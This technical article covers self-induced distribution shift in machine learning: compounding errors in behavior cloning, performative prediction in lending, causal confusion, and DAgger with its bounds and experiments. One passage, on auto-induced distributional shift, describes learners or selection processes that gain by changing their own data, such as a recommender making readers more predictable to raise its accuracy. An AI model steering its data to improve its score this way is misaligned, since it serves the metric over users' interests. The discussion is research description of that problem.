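# Self-induced distribution shift: imitation learning, performative prediction and auto-induced shift

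## What is self-induced distribution shift?

Self-induced distribution shift occurs when a machine-learning system's own actions or predictions change the data it encounters. Engineers usually train a system on a fixed set of examples, but once it is deployed, its outputs, such as steering commands, recommendations, loan decisions or warnings, affect which examples come next. Researchers study the consequences in three areas. Imitation learning concerns systems that learn a task by copying an expert. Performative prediction concerns forecasts that affect the outcomes they predict. Work on auto-induced distributional shift concerns when a learner benefits from changing its own data.

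The standard example is a neural network that learns to steer a car from recordings of a careful driver. Engineers train it to predict the driver's steering angle from the camera image. The driver keeps to the middle of the lane, so almost no image shows the car close to the verge. When the network takes over, it makes a small steering error that moves the car slightly to the right. The camera image is now slightly unfamiliar, so the next prediction is slightly worse, and the car edges towards the verge, where the recordings don't show how to correct its course. Pomerleau described this problem in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* while building ALVINN, a network that steered a modified Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. He shifted and rotated each camera image in software, by up to 1.25 meters and 6 degrees, to make 14 extra images of a misplaced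 van, and adjusted the steering angle for each. Decades later, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at the chipmaker NVIDIA wrote in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* that without examples of recovery "the car will slowly drift off the road," and they used a similar method to prevent this.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) rules out a weak model and too little data as explanations for the failures in a video-game version of the task. A linear predictor is adequate for the steering, its error on held-out recordings is close to its training error, and the failures persist even with a very large training set. The model is accurate on images recorded while the driver steers, but it sees different images when it steers itself.

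Imitation learners can drift, but they do not always do so. In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, Kieto (2026) trained a model to copy a simulator's autopilot from about 3.3 hours of recordings. The model drove for hours without a collision, though it was alone on the road. It probably helped that each recording began with the car up to 25 centimeters off its line and up to 3 degrees off its heading, so the data included some slightly wrong positions. An early version trained on seven minutes of manual driving also followed the road, but crashed in about one run in ten.

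A model that only makes predictions can also change the distribution it faces. In an example from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), a bank's model forecasts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a high interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher payments make default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, trace this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy it described.

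The loan example depends on higher interest rates increasing default, and they do, but the effect is modest. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*, analyzed an experiment in which a bank randomly assigned 144,000 holders of a Mexican credit card to annual rates between 15% and 45%. Over 26 months, default was 2.5 percentage points lower at the lowest rate than at the highest, against a base of 19%. Regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted a gap of 8.6 points. Among the newest borrowers, the rate made no difference. Because the bank set the rates at random and not from a forecast, the experiment tests only the link from interest rate to default.

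### The basic terms

Supervised learning starts from a training distribution D, a probability distribution over examples. Each example z pairs an input x with a correct answer y. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on that example. It might be 1 for a wrong steering choice and 0 for a right one, or the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. Training searches for the parameters with the lowest average loss.

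Low training loss carries over to new cases only under an assumption, usually that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same D and none influences another. Bagnell remarks that classical supervised learning "exists in a vacuum" because it assumes that predictions have no effect on the world. The car violates both parts of the i.i.d. assumption, since its steering at one moment affects the next image, and its images come from a different distribution than the driver's did.

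For a system that acts, a state is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, heading and speed. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what an agent observes to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The horizon T is the number of steps in one run of a task. Kieto's policy acts 20 times a second, so a one-minute drive has T = 1,200.

Every policy induces a state distribution, d_π. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) define d_π as the average of the state distributions at steps 1 to T when the policy is run from the start. The careful driver's distribution is concentrated near the center of the lane, while the copy's may have a long tail towards the verge. Two policies can choose the same action in 99% of the driver's states and still have very different state distributions, because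 one early disagreement can alter every state after it.

### One objective for both problems

The car and the loan have the same mathematical form. With E standing for the average over examples, ordinary training and actual deployment compare like this:

Training: choose θ to minimize E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Deployment: θ scores E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The distribution map D gives the data distribution D(θ) that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. The parameters appear once in the first line and twice in the second, where they determine the model's answers and also help determine which cases it has to answer. Perdomo and colleagues call the second quantity performative risk.

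The imitation learning objective in Ross and colleagues is to find the policy π that minimizes E[ℓ(s, π)], with states s drawn from d_π, the policy's own state distribution (their equation 1). Replacing π with θ and d_π with D(θ) turns this objective into the minimization of performative risk. Behavior cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict an expert's recorded actions. It minimizes the same loss, but with states drawn from the expert's distribution (their equation 2).

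The second appearance of θ makes the problem much harder. Ross and colleagues note that the objective can stop being convex (bowl-shaped, so a search can't get stuck at a point that isn't the lowest) even if the loss in each state is convex. We also usually can't write down d_π, and can only sample from it by running π. Similarly, a bank observes D(θ) only for models it has deployed.

Some invented figures show how far the two lines can come apart. A bank's present model forecasts a 10% default rate for a group of borrowers, the bank charges its standard interest rate, and 10% do default. Suppose a forecast of 5% would lead to cheaper loans and 6% defaults, and a forecast of 20% to dearer loans and 14% defaults. With squared loss, the averages are:

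| Forecast | Defaults that follow | Loss on the old data | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 0.0925 | 0.0565 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| 20% | 14% | 0.1000 | 0.1240 |

The 10% forecast has the lowest loss of the three on the old records, but after deployment the 5% forecast has the lowest by a wide margin, because cheap loans make defaults rarer and a forecaster's loss is smaller when defaults are rare. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split performative risk into two parts. The first is the loss on the data produced under the present model, and they call reducing it learning. The second is the change in loss that comes from shifting the data, which they call steering. For the 5% forecast, the first part is 0.0925 and the second is −0.0360. The bank's error falls even though the bank has learned nothing new about its borrowers. Whether a training procedure would find such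 a gain by itself depends on the incentives that the details of the procedure create.

Imitation learning and performative prediction differ in what changes. In imitation learning, only the frequency of the states changes, while the expert's correct answer in each state stays fixed. For example, a car half a meter from the edge of the road needs the same steering angle whether the expert or the learner drove it there. In performative prediction, the outcome itself may change, as when a higher interest rate causes a borrower to default. A perfect copy of the expert would visit exactly the expert's states, so the shift in imitation learning disappears as the copying error goes to zero. But a lending model that fits last year's borrowers perfectly may still change this year's borrowers as soon as the bank acts on it.

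### Where the shift comes from, and what it changes

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a crash-prediction algorithm trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. A shift is self-induced to the extent that it would not have happened if the system had been absent or different. The snow would have fallen without the algorithm, so this shift is not self-induced.

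In real data, self-induced shift is usually mixed with shift from outside causes. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, therefore model the data at time t as a mixture, D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t)·D(θ) + α_t·P_t. Here D(θ) is a distribution that responds to the model, P_t is one that drifts for outside reasons, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is the share of P_t. An engineer who watches the incoming data sees only the mixture, but the two kinds of shift need different remedies. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose performance declines. A loose camera mount needs repair, whereas a robot that reaches new states through its own mistakes needs training in how to recover. Retraining on every deviation could teach the model to compensate for a machine that is wearing out.

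Distribution shifts also differ in which part of the data changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and answer, p(y|x), stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night. In concept shift, p(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different answer.

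Either kind of shift can come from outside or from the system itself. The drifting car is an example of self-induced covariate shift, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, calls the covariate shift problem. The loan example is self-induced concept shift, because an applicant with the same income and history has become more likely to default. A wave of layoffs would have a similar effect from outside. Castellanos and colleagues found that losing a job raised default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, seven times the effect of the 30-point change in interest rates. A news recommender can cause both kinds of shift at once. In the examples of Krueger and colleagues, inflammatory stories drive moderate readers away, which changes who the users are, and exposure to a false story makes it seem more accurate, which changes what a given user will click.

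The distinction between the two kinds depends on what counts as an input. If the bank adds the interest rate to its list of inputs, the chance of default for a given applicant at a given rate may stay the same. The loan example is then a covariate shift, because the change is in how many applicants face high rates.

Terminology varies between papers. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses "shift" only for a change in the rule that generates the interaction, with the policy held fixed. By that definition, the drifting car has undergone no shift, because the road, camera and steering all behave as before. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses "endogenous non-stationarity" for nearly the opposite case, in which people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to a deployed policy and so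 change the rules it faces. Self-induced distribution shift is an umbrella term that covers both the drifting car and this kind of adaptation.

### Three time scales

Within a single run, as with the car, the policy's parameters stay fixed while its states change from one step to the next. One error can lead to more, and Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that in the worst case the total cost of these errors grows with the square of the horizon.

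The parameters also change from one deployment to the next. The bank issues loans under one model, collects a year of repayments, retrains on them and deploys the result, which produces new repayments. The basic theory ignores what happens within each round. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the distribution map as stateless, meaning that deploying the same model always yields the same distribution, whatever came before. Repeated retraining may settle on a model that further retraining leaves unchanged, which researchers call performatively stable, or it may never settle.

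The slowest process is selection among learners. Krueger and colleagues study population-based training, which trains several learners in parallel and, at intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner may be myopic, meaning that its training improves only its present score and gives no credit for later effects. But selection works over a longer time scale and can reveal an incentive that was hidden at the shorter one. It compares learners after some of those later effects have occurred, so it can favor a learner whose earlier outputs happened to make its later data easier, even though no single training update rewarded this.

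### When the shift is harmless or wanted

Self-induced distribution shift is not necessarily a fault. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of an imminent collision. When the driver hears the alarm and brakes, the predicted collision does not happen. The system has changed its own data and made its forecast false, which is what its makers wanted. Krueger and colleagues consider the shift desirable if it serves the goal people had in mind, here fewer crashes, and undesirable if it only improves the system's score, as when a recommender becomes more accurate by making its readers more predictable.

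Even useful shifts make later data harder to interpret. After the alarm has been in use for a while, the records will contain many fast approaches that ended safely, and a team that retrains the model on them without noting when the alarm sounded will teach it that fast approaches are safe. The same problem arises in hospitals, where acting on a forecast can make it look wrong or right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) compares a model that forecasts readmission with one that forecasts death. When a forecast of high readmission risk prompts follow-up care and the patient stays well, the forecast is recorded as an error. A forecast of high mortality risk may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the forecast is recorded as correct.

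## How do small errors grow when a policy learns by copying?

A policy trained by behavior cloning makes few mistakes in the states its expert visits. How badly a long run goes depends on what happens after the first mistake, when the policy may enter states that the recordings never covered. Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on the damage. Suppose that each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J(π) be the expected total cost of running policy π for T steps. If the learner's action differs from the expert's with probability ε, averaged over the expert's states, then

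J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

In ordinary supervised learning, T predictions with error rate ε produce Tε mistakes on average. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 0.1 mistakes, while the theorem allows an extra cost of up to 10.

### The proof

Suppose the expert and the learner start in the same state and face the same random events, and the expert always takes the same action in a given state.

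1. The two stay together until the learner first picks a different action. Up to that moment the learner sees only states that the expert also sees. The chance that they separate at step i is therefore at most ε_i, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step.
2. The chance that they have separated by step t is at most the sum ε_1 + … + ε_t.
3. After they separate, assume the worst, which is that the learner pays 1 at every step and the expert pays 0. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most the same sum.
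4. The error rates average ε over the run, so the sum is never more than Tε. Adding up T steps gives T²ε.

Step 3 is pessimistic because the training data contain no information about how the learner behaves away from the expert's path. The bound is also loose by a factor of about two when the error rate is the same at every step, since the total is then ε(1 + 2 + … + T), or roughly T²ε/2. The total reaches T²ε only if every run that goes wrong does so at the first step.

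A run's total cost cannot exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε. At ε = 0.001, the theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for runs of 1,000 steps or more.

### How much recovery matters

Consider a learner driving around a track. At each step on the track it has a 0.001 chance of leaving, and it pays 1 for every step it spends off the track. Once off, it returns with probability r per step. If p_t is the chance of being off the track at step t, then p_0 = 0 and

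p_(t+1) = (1 − r)·p_t + 0.001·(1 − p_t).

The expected cost of a run is the sum of p_1 to p_T:

| Chance of return per step | Cost over 100 steps | Cost over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 4.9 | 368 |
| r = 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.8 |
| r = 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Bound, T²ε | 10 | 1,000 |

The expert never leaves the track, so all three learners have the same ε and can't be distinguished by testing them on the expert's recordings. Yet over 1,000 steps, one learner's cost is 368 times another's, because they differ in how likely they are to return to the track after an error. Making the run ten times longer raises the cost about 75-fold for the learner that never returns, but only about elevenfold for the learner with a one-in-ten chance of returning. To match that learner's cost over 1,000 steps through accuracy alone, the learner that never returns would need an error rate about fifty times lower.

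Bagnell similarly advises reading T as an effective horizon, the time over which one mistake can propagate, rather than as the number of decisions in a run. With r = 0.1, an excursion off the track lasts ten steps on average. The cost of a long run of T steps is then close to T × ε × 10, which grows in proportion to T.

### Can the worst case happen?

The quadratic growth is real in some problems. Ross and colleagues cite an example that Kääriäinen published in 2006, in which a learner predicts a sequence one output at a time. During training it sees the correct previous output and errs with probability ε. At test time it sees its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes is

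T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

A sequence made from two symbols, in which each symbol repeats the one before, behaves this way. After one slip, the learner repeats the wrong symbol until a second slip corrects it. This is the track example with r = ε. At ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000. For small ε, the number of mistakes grows with T²ε.

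In Ross and Bagnell's example, the cloned policy's cost is (1 − εT)·J(expert) + T²ε, which equals the bound only when the expert's cost is zero. A learner would have the same cost if it went wrong at the start with probability εT, incurring a cost of 1 at every step, and otherwise did as well as the expert.

Rajaraman and colleagues point out that this example assumes a learner with error rate ε, but a real behavior cloning algorithm would copy the expert perfectly there after a single demonstration. They proved that for every learner given N demonstrations in a world with |S| states, there is some task on which it loses at least |S|T²/N, up to a constant factor and the cap of T. This holds even if the learner can question the expert during its own runs. Behavior cloning matches that rate if the expert is deterministic, because it then errs only in states that no demonstration reached. Those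 states make up at most about |S|/N of the expert's visits, and substituting this for ε in the theorem gives |S|T²/N. In these worst cases, a run twice as long needs four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

### Causal confusion

These results show that drift can ruin a good copy, but not that drift caused any particular failure. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) argued that many failures begin when a policy mistakes a by-product of the expert's action for its cause. They imagined two driving networks. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It can reach a low training loss by predicting braking from the light alone, but the light comes on only after braking starts, so when the network drives, it has no cue to start braking. The other network drives better despite having less information,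 because its view of the dashboard is masked and it has to watch for pedestrians.

Their experiments used simpler tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to climb a hill), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action as an input. In the games, the previous action appeared as a small number drawn on the screen. All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out demonstrations. Those without the extra input approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, but those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policy given the previous action had lower validation loss but still scored worse.

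A low ε can hide this problem. Suppose a driver switches between accelerating and braking once every 50 steps. A policy that always repeats the previous action agrees with the driver 98% of the time, so its ε is only 0.02. But it is wrong every time the driver switches, and if it starts by accelerating, it never brakes.

De Haan and colleagues cite results by Wang and colleagues from the video game Grand Theft Auto V as evidence from more realistic driving. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted held-out actions better than one that did not (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it covered little more than half the distance, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the spread in collisions was wide. The comparison shows that seeing past positions made the driving worse, but not that confusion about causes was the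 reason.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs the expert responds to. They trained one network to act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets and kept those that worked best. When they judged each subset by the reward the network earned with it, the method found the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of runs. They also judged subsets by asking the expert what it would do in selected states. On these two tasks, this took far fewer questions than DAgger, which trains on expert corrections in states the learner reaches, but it did not work on the Atari games.

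### Three regimes of covariate shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal diagnosis. The learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe all the relevant variables, so there was no confounder in the usual sense of a hidden common cause. Spencer and colleagues instead blame limited data or an inadequate model, because cloning would learn the right rule with unlimited data covering every situation and a model able to represent the expert's policy. In their account, the learner relies on a feature that predicts the expert's actions well, and its own actions then change that feature. They call this feedback-driven covariate shift. They also reran experiments in which de Haan and others had reported poor results from cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different models.

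Both sides agree that a policy relying on the previous action can predict the expert's recorded actions well and still perform badly when it acts for itself. They disagree about whether better data and models would fix this. The results of de Haan and colleagues don't settle the question, since extra demonstrations fixed some of their policies but not others.

Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems into three regimes. Two quantities matter besides ε and T. The density ratio C is the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert. The recovery cost u is the most that one wrong action can add to total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

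| Regime | Can the model represent the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Limit on cloning's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Falls to 0 with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, so C is finite | The smaller of TCuε and T²ε |
| Hard | No | Some of them never | T²ε |

The Goldilocks bound has a short proof. If the learner visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error rate on its own states is at most Cε. Each error adds at most u, so over T steps the errors add at most CuεT. Suppose the learner spends 1% of its time off the track and the expert 0.2%, so that C is 5. With u = 10, ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound is 50 instead of 1,000. If the expert never leaves the track but the learner does, C is infinite and the problem is hard, even if the expert could easily have driven back. A low recovery cost helps a cloned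 policy only if the demonstrations include recoveries.

In the Goldilocks regime, Spencer and colleagues propose correcting the shift with a simulator, without further help from the expert. Running the learner in the simulator shows which states it visits, and training then gives more weight to demonstrations from states that the learner visits more often than the expert does. With exact weights the limit becomes uTε, where ε is now the reweighted error, which can be up to C times the original. In the hard regime, there are no demonstrations to reweight for the states that the expert never visited, so the learner needs more help from the expert.

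Spencer and colleagues suspect that many practical problems belong to the Goldilocks regime, but they did not measure this. Their experiments showed that common benchmarks are easy. With 25 demonstrations and seven random seeds, plain cloning came close to the expert on most of seven control tasks. It matched the expert's score of 500 on CartPole, and scored 3,258 on Hopper against the expert's 3,554 and 4,605 on HalfCheetah against the expert's 4,487. Its weakest result was on Ant, where it scored 3,353 against the expert's 4,186 and scores varied widely. These results left no room to show that their correction improves on cloning, and they make success on these benchmarks poor evidence that a method prevents compounding errors.

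### What later work found

Later papers use the terms of both causal confusion and covariate shift. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) narrows causal confusion to the case where a policy repeats the previous action, and calls this the copycat problem. It studies policies that can infer the previous action from past observations without being given it as an input. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) treats the copycat problem and feedback-driven covariate shift as variations of one problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) keeps the causal approach but removes the need to query the expert or measure rewards. It varies the starting state to find inputs that the policy should ignore.

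Spencer and colleagues had conceded one exception, which is that cloning can fail even with unlimited data if a common cause is hidden. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) analyzes such a case, in which hidden noise affects the expert's actions and also leaves traces in the recorded history. A policy cloned from that history fails to match the expert. The proposed remedy is to separate the expert's rule from the noise by using only history old enough to be independent of the present noise.

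Removing history from the inputs is not always possible. A robot searching drawers for a key has to remember which ones it has opened. *BPP* (Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested four such tasks on a two-armed robot. Adding past camera images lowered success from 40% to 25% on scooping marshmallows and from 11% to 0% on the drawer search. It raised success from 0% to 5% on swapping mugs and from 6.5% to 21% on a stacking puzzle.

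Sobol Mark and colleagues trace the harm to poor coverage of possible histories. The number of histories grows exponentially with their length, so demonstrations contain only a tiny fraction of those a robot can create through its own mistakes. In a simulated task of typing a password, they trained the network to output how many buttons it had pressed, which is exactly what it needed to remember. These counts became more accurate on expert runs, but on the network's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Giving the policy only a few key moments from the past, which greatly reduces the number of possible histories, raised average success on the real robot from 13% to 54%. On the mug task, enough extra demonstrations also closed the gap, which fits Spencer and colleagues' explanation.

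More data does not always help. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) built a simulator that generates endless new demonstrations, so that no policy could overfit. Adding history to the policies' input still lowered the training loss but worsened performance. They leave open whether the policies copied past actions or encountered more kinds of unfamiliar input. The result is compatible with Spencer and colleagues' argument, which requires demonstrations of every situation as well as unlimited data. The simulator was designed to produce demonstrations that follow narrow paths, as human ones do, so even an endless supply may never include the histories that a learner's mistakes create.

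Park and Levine also found signs that compounding errors are only part of the explanation. Policies that chose one action at a time almost always failed, while policies that committed to 25 actions at once did well. This could be because fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to build up. But a policy that still chose an action at every step, based on a state up to nine steps old, also did well, though not as well as the 25-action policies. Part of the trouble seems to be that human-like demonstrations follow a plan that the current state doesn't reveal.

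In another test, Park and Levine gave policies the same information but scaled the input features differently. Training and validation errors were almost identical, but success rates differed greatly. They also measured how much each policy's actions differed from the scripted expert's in the states the policy itself reached, and this error tracked success better than validation error did.

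## Do expert corrections on the learner's own path stop the growth?

One way to fill the gaps in a cloned policy's training data is to let the learner act, see which states it reaches, and ask the expert what to do in them. Ross and colleagues turned this into an algorithm called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). They proved that it can reduce the growth of errors from quadratic to linear in the horizon, as long as the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes with little added loss.

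### How DAgger works

1. The expert performs the task. Store each state with the expert's action and train a first policy on these pairs.
2. Run the current policy for T steps, once or several times, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.
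6. After N rounds, compare the policies on validation runs and keep the best.

In step 3 the expert only supplies labels, and the learner's own actions decide where the run goes. If the steering network drifts to the verge in round two, the run records images of the verge, which the expert labels "steer left." The next policy is trained on those images, so it makes different mistakes, and its run records different images.

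The expert may waste time correcting early policies in states that no later policy will visit. Ross and colleagues therefore allow a variant in which the expert chooses a share β of the actions during data collection, and β shrinks from round to round.

Ross and Bagnell had earlier proposed two other methods that train on the learner's own states. Forward training learns a separate policy for every time step. The policy for step 5 trains on the states that the policies for steps 1 to 4 produce, so the distribution is the same in training and in use. But a one-minute drive could need 1,200 policies, trained one after another, and the learner can't be used until the last is finished. SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) starts from the expert's policy and in each round moves some probability from the expert to a newly trained policy. With α = 0.1, the expert still chooses 12% of the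 actions after 20 rounds. The finished learner drops the expert and picks at random among the 20 trained policies at every step, with the most weight on the earliest.

### Why low error on the learner's own states is enough

Suppose that a policy π disagrees with the expert with probability ε, averaged this time over the states that π itself visits. With u as the recovery cost, Ross and colleagues show that

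J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε.

The proof uses runs in which the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert acts for the rest. Runs with handovers after t − 1 and t steps have the same distribution of states at step t, because the learner controls both until then. They differ only in who acts at step t, since the expert controls both afterwards. If the learner and the expert would choose the same action at that step, the expected costs are equal. Otherwise they differ by at most u. Delaying the handover by one step therefore adds to the expected cost at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step. It takes T such delays to go from the expert acting throughout, with expected cost J(expert), to the learner acting throughout, with expected cost J(π). The chances of disagreement sum to Tε, so J(π) is at most J(expert) + uTε.

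With ε = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 10, the extra cost is at most 10, compared with 1,000 from the T²ε theorem for cloning. But ε is the error on the learner's own states in the new bound and on the expert's states in the cloning theorem. In the track example, the learner that never returns spends 37% of a 1,000-step run off the track, where it keeps failing to steer back as an expert would. Its error on its own states is therefore about 0.37, which makes the new bound useless. The hard part is finding a policy with low error on its own states, because those states change whenever the policy does.

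### Why DAgger finds such a policy

Online learning is the branch of theory that deals with moving targets of this kind. In round i, an algorithm commits to a policy π_i and only then finds out the loss function ℓ_i for that round, which may differ from all the earlier ones. Its average regret is its own average loss minus the average loss of the best single policy, picked in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret has a limit γ_N that goes to zero as the number of rounds N grows:

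(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) ≤ γ_N.

Ross and colleagues define ℓ_i(π) as the error of π on the states that π_i visits. The first term is therefore the average error of the successive policies, each on its own states. The second term, ε_N, is the lowest error that any single policy in the class can reach on the pooled states of all rounds. The average in the first term is therefore at most ε_N + γ_N, so at least one policy has an error no higher than ε_N + γ_N on its own states.

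For example, suppose three successive policies have errors of 0.30, 0.08 and 0.04 on their own states, an average of 0.14. If the best single policy has an error of 0.05 on the pooled states, the average regret is 0.09. The argument shows only that some policy has an error of 0.14 or less. It doesn't show that the last policy is the best, so DAgger ends with a validation step.

Retraining on all the data so far is an online algorithm called Follow-the-Leader. It is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex (curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount), and the regret then shrinks roughly as 1/N. With unlimited runs per round, slightly more than uT rounds are enough to find a policy whose cost is at most J(expert) + uTε_N plus a constant. With a fixed number of runs per round, the proof requires on the order of u²T² rounds.

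The guarantee assumes an expert who can label any state, including states a competent person would never get into. It also needs a small ε_N. A model that can barely copy normal driving may be unable to copy the recoveries too, and then more rounds don't help. Neural networks break the convexity condition, so the theorem is a useful guide for them but its guarantee doesn't hold.

*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) introduces OVI, an algorithm that requires less of the learner's model. The model only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, which gives the expected total reward after each action. This function can be much simpler than the expert's policy, for instance when the expert chooses arbitrarily among equally good actions. The paper proves that this weaker condition is not generally enough for learners that work only from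 recordings. In simulated control tasks, OVI beat DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. However, the number of expert queries in OVI's guarantee is large, because it grows with the fifth power of the horizon. The analysis in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds a separate benefit when the expert is noisy, because the learner can use labels for single states instead of training on whole runs contaminated by the expert's mistakes.

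### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A linear model set the steering five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel image, and a human player supplied the labels. Each of 20 rounds added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples. Plain cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe, the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, whereas the theory calls for hundreds or thousands of rounds.

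In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planner that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly, while the learner had only features of the screen and its own recent actions. Stages were about 4,250 units long, and the score was the average distance Mario covered. DAgger reached 2,980 when the expert chose actions only in the first round, and 3,030 when the expert's share halved each round. The cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings had no examples of what to do right next to an obstacle. SEARN, an older method, was unstable when Ross and colleagues set it to replace its policy completely in every round.

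The last test was handwriting recognition on about 6,600 words, with each word read from left to right. A classifier given each character alone got 82% right. Adding the previous letter as an input, with the correct letter always supplied in training, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger, which trained on the classifier's own predictions of the previous letter, reached 85.5%. SEARN with complete replacement did about as well here. The classifier's output affects only a small part of its next input, so there is little self-induced shift to correct.

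### When mistakes can't be undone

If one wrong action can ruin the rest of a run, u is close to T, and uTε is no better than T²ε. The worst-case result of Rajaraman and colleagues relies on this possibility and applies whether or not the learner may query the expert. Their construction contains a bad state that gives no reward and that even the expert can't leave. Some states will not appear in any of the N training runs. When the learner later reaches one of them, it has no information about what the expert would do or where each action leads, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess puts it in the bad state for the rest of the run.

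*On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) rules out such traps by assuming a limit, u, on the recovery cost. A learner that queries the expert during N runs can then reduce its extra cost to about u|S|T/N, where |S| is the number of states. No learner can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. A learner that has only recordings can still lose |S|T²/N on some task, even if u is as low as 1. For T = 1,000 and u = 10, the two guarantees differ by a factor of 100. Corrections therefore stop the quadratic growth, but only in tasks where the expert could have recovered from the learner's mistakes.

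*How to Guide Your Learner* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) points out that many risky tasks do not meet this condition. In its method, AdapMen, the expert takes over only when the learner's next action would lose more reward than a threshold p. The slips that the expert lets pass add at most pT to the total loss, and the remaining errors add at most δεT², where δ is the share of steps on which the expert steps in and ε is the learner's error on the states stored from those steps. With T = 1,000, ε = 0.001, p = 0.005 and δ = 0.02, the total loss is at most 5 + 20 = 25. Raising p lowers δ but lets more small slips through, so the method gains most when serious mistakes are rare, as Liu and colleagues report they were in their driving and Atari tasks.

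### What a label costs

Some theorists doubt that querying the expert is needed when the model can represent the expert exactly. They count whole demonstrations, and by that measure no interactive method beats cloning in general. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead, since an expert who corrects a learner need not label an entire run. Their algorithm STAGGER runs the current policy, asks the expert to label one random state from the run, and updates the policy.

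After N labels, STAGGER falls short of the expert's reward by at most about uT·log B/N, where B is the number of policies in the class. For cloning from M full demonstrations, the bound is R·log B/M, where R is the maximum reward of a run. If an interactive label costs C times as much as a recorded one, the budget for N interactive labels buys CN/T demonstrations, which gives cloning a bound of RT·log B/(CN). STAGGER therefore has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u. For R = 1,000 and u = 10, querying is worthwhile as long as an interactive label costs much less than 100 recorded ones. In four simulated control tasks with 1,000-step runs, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

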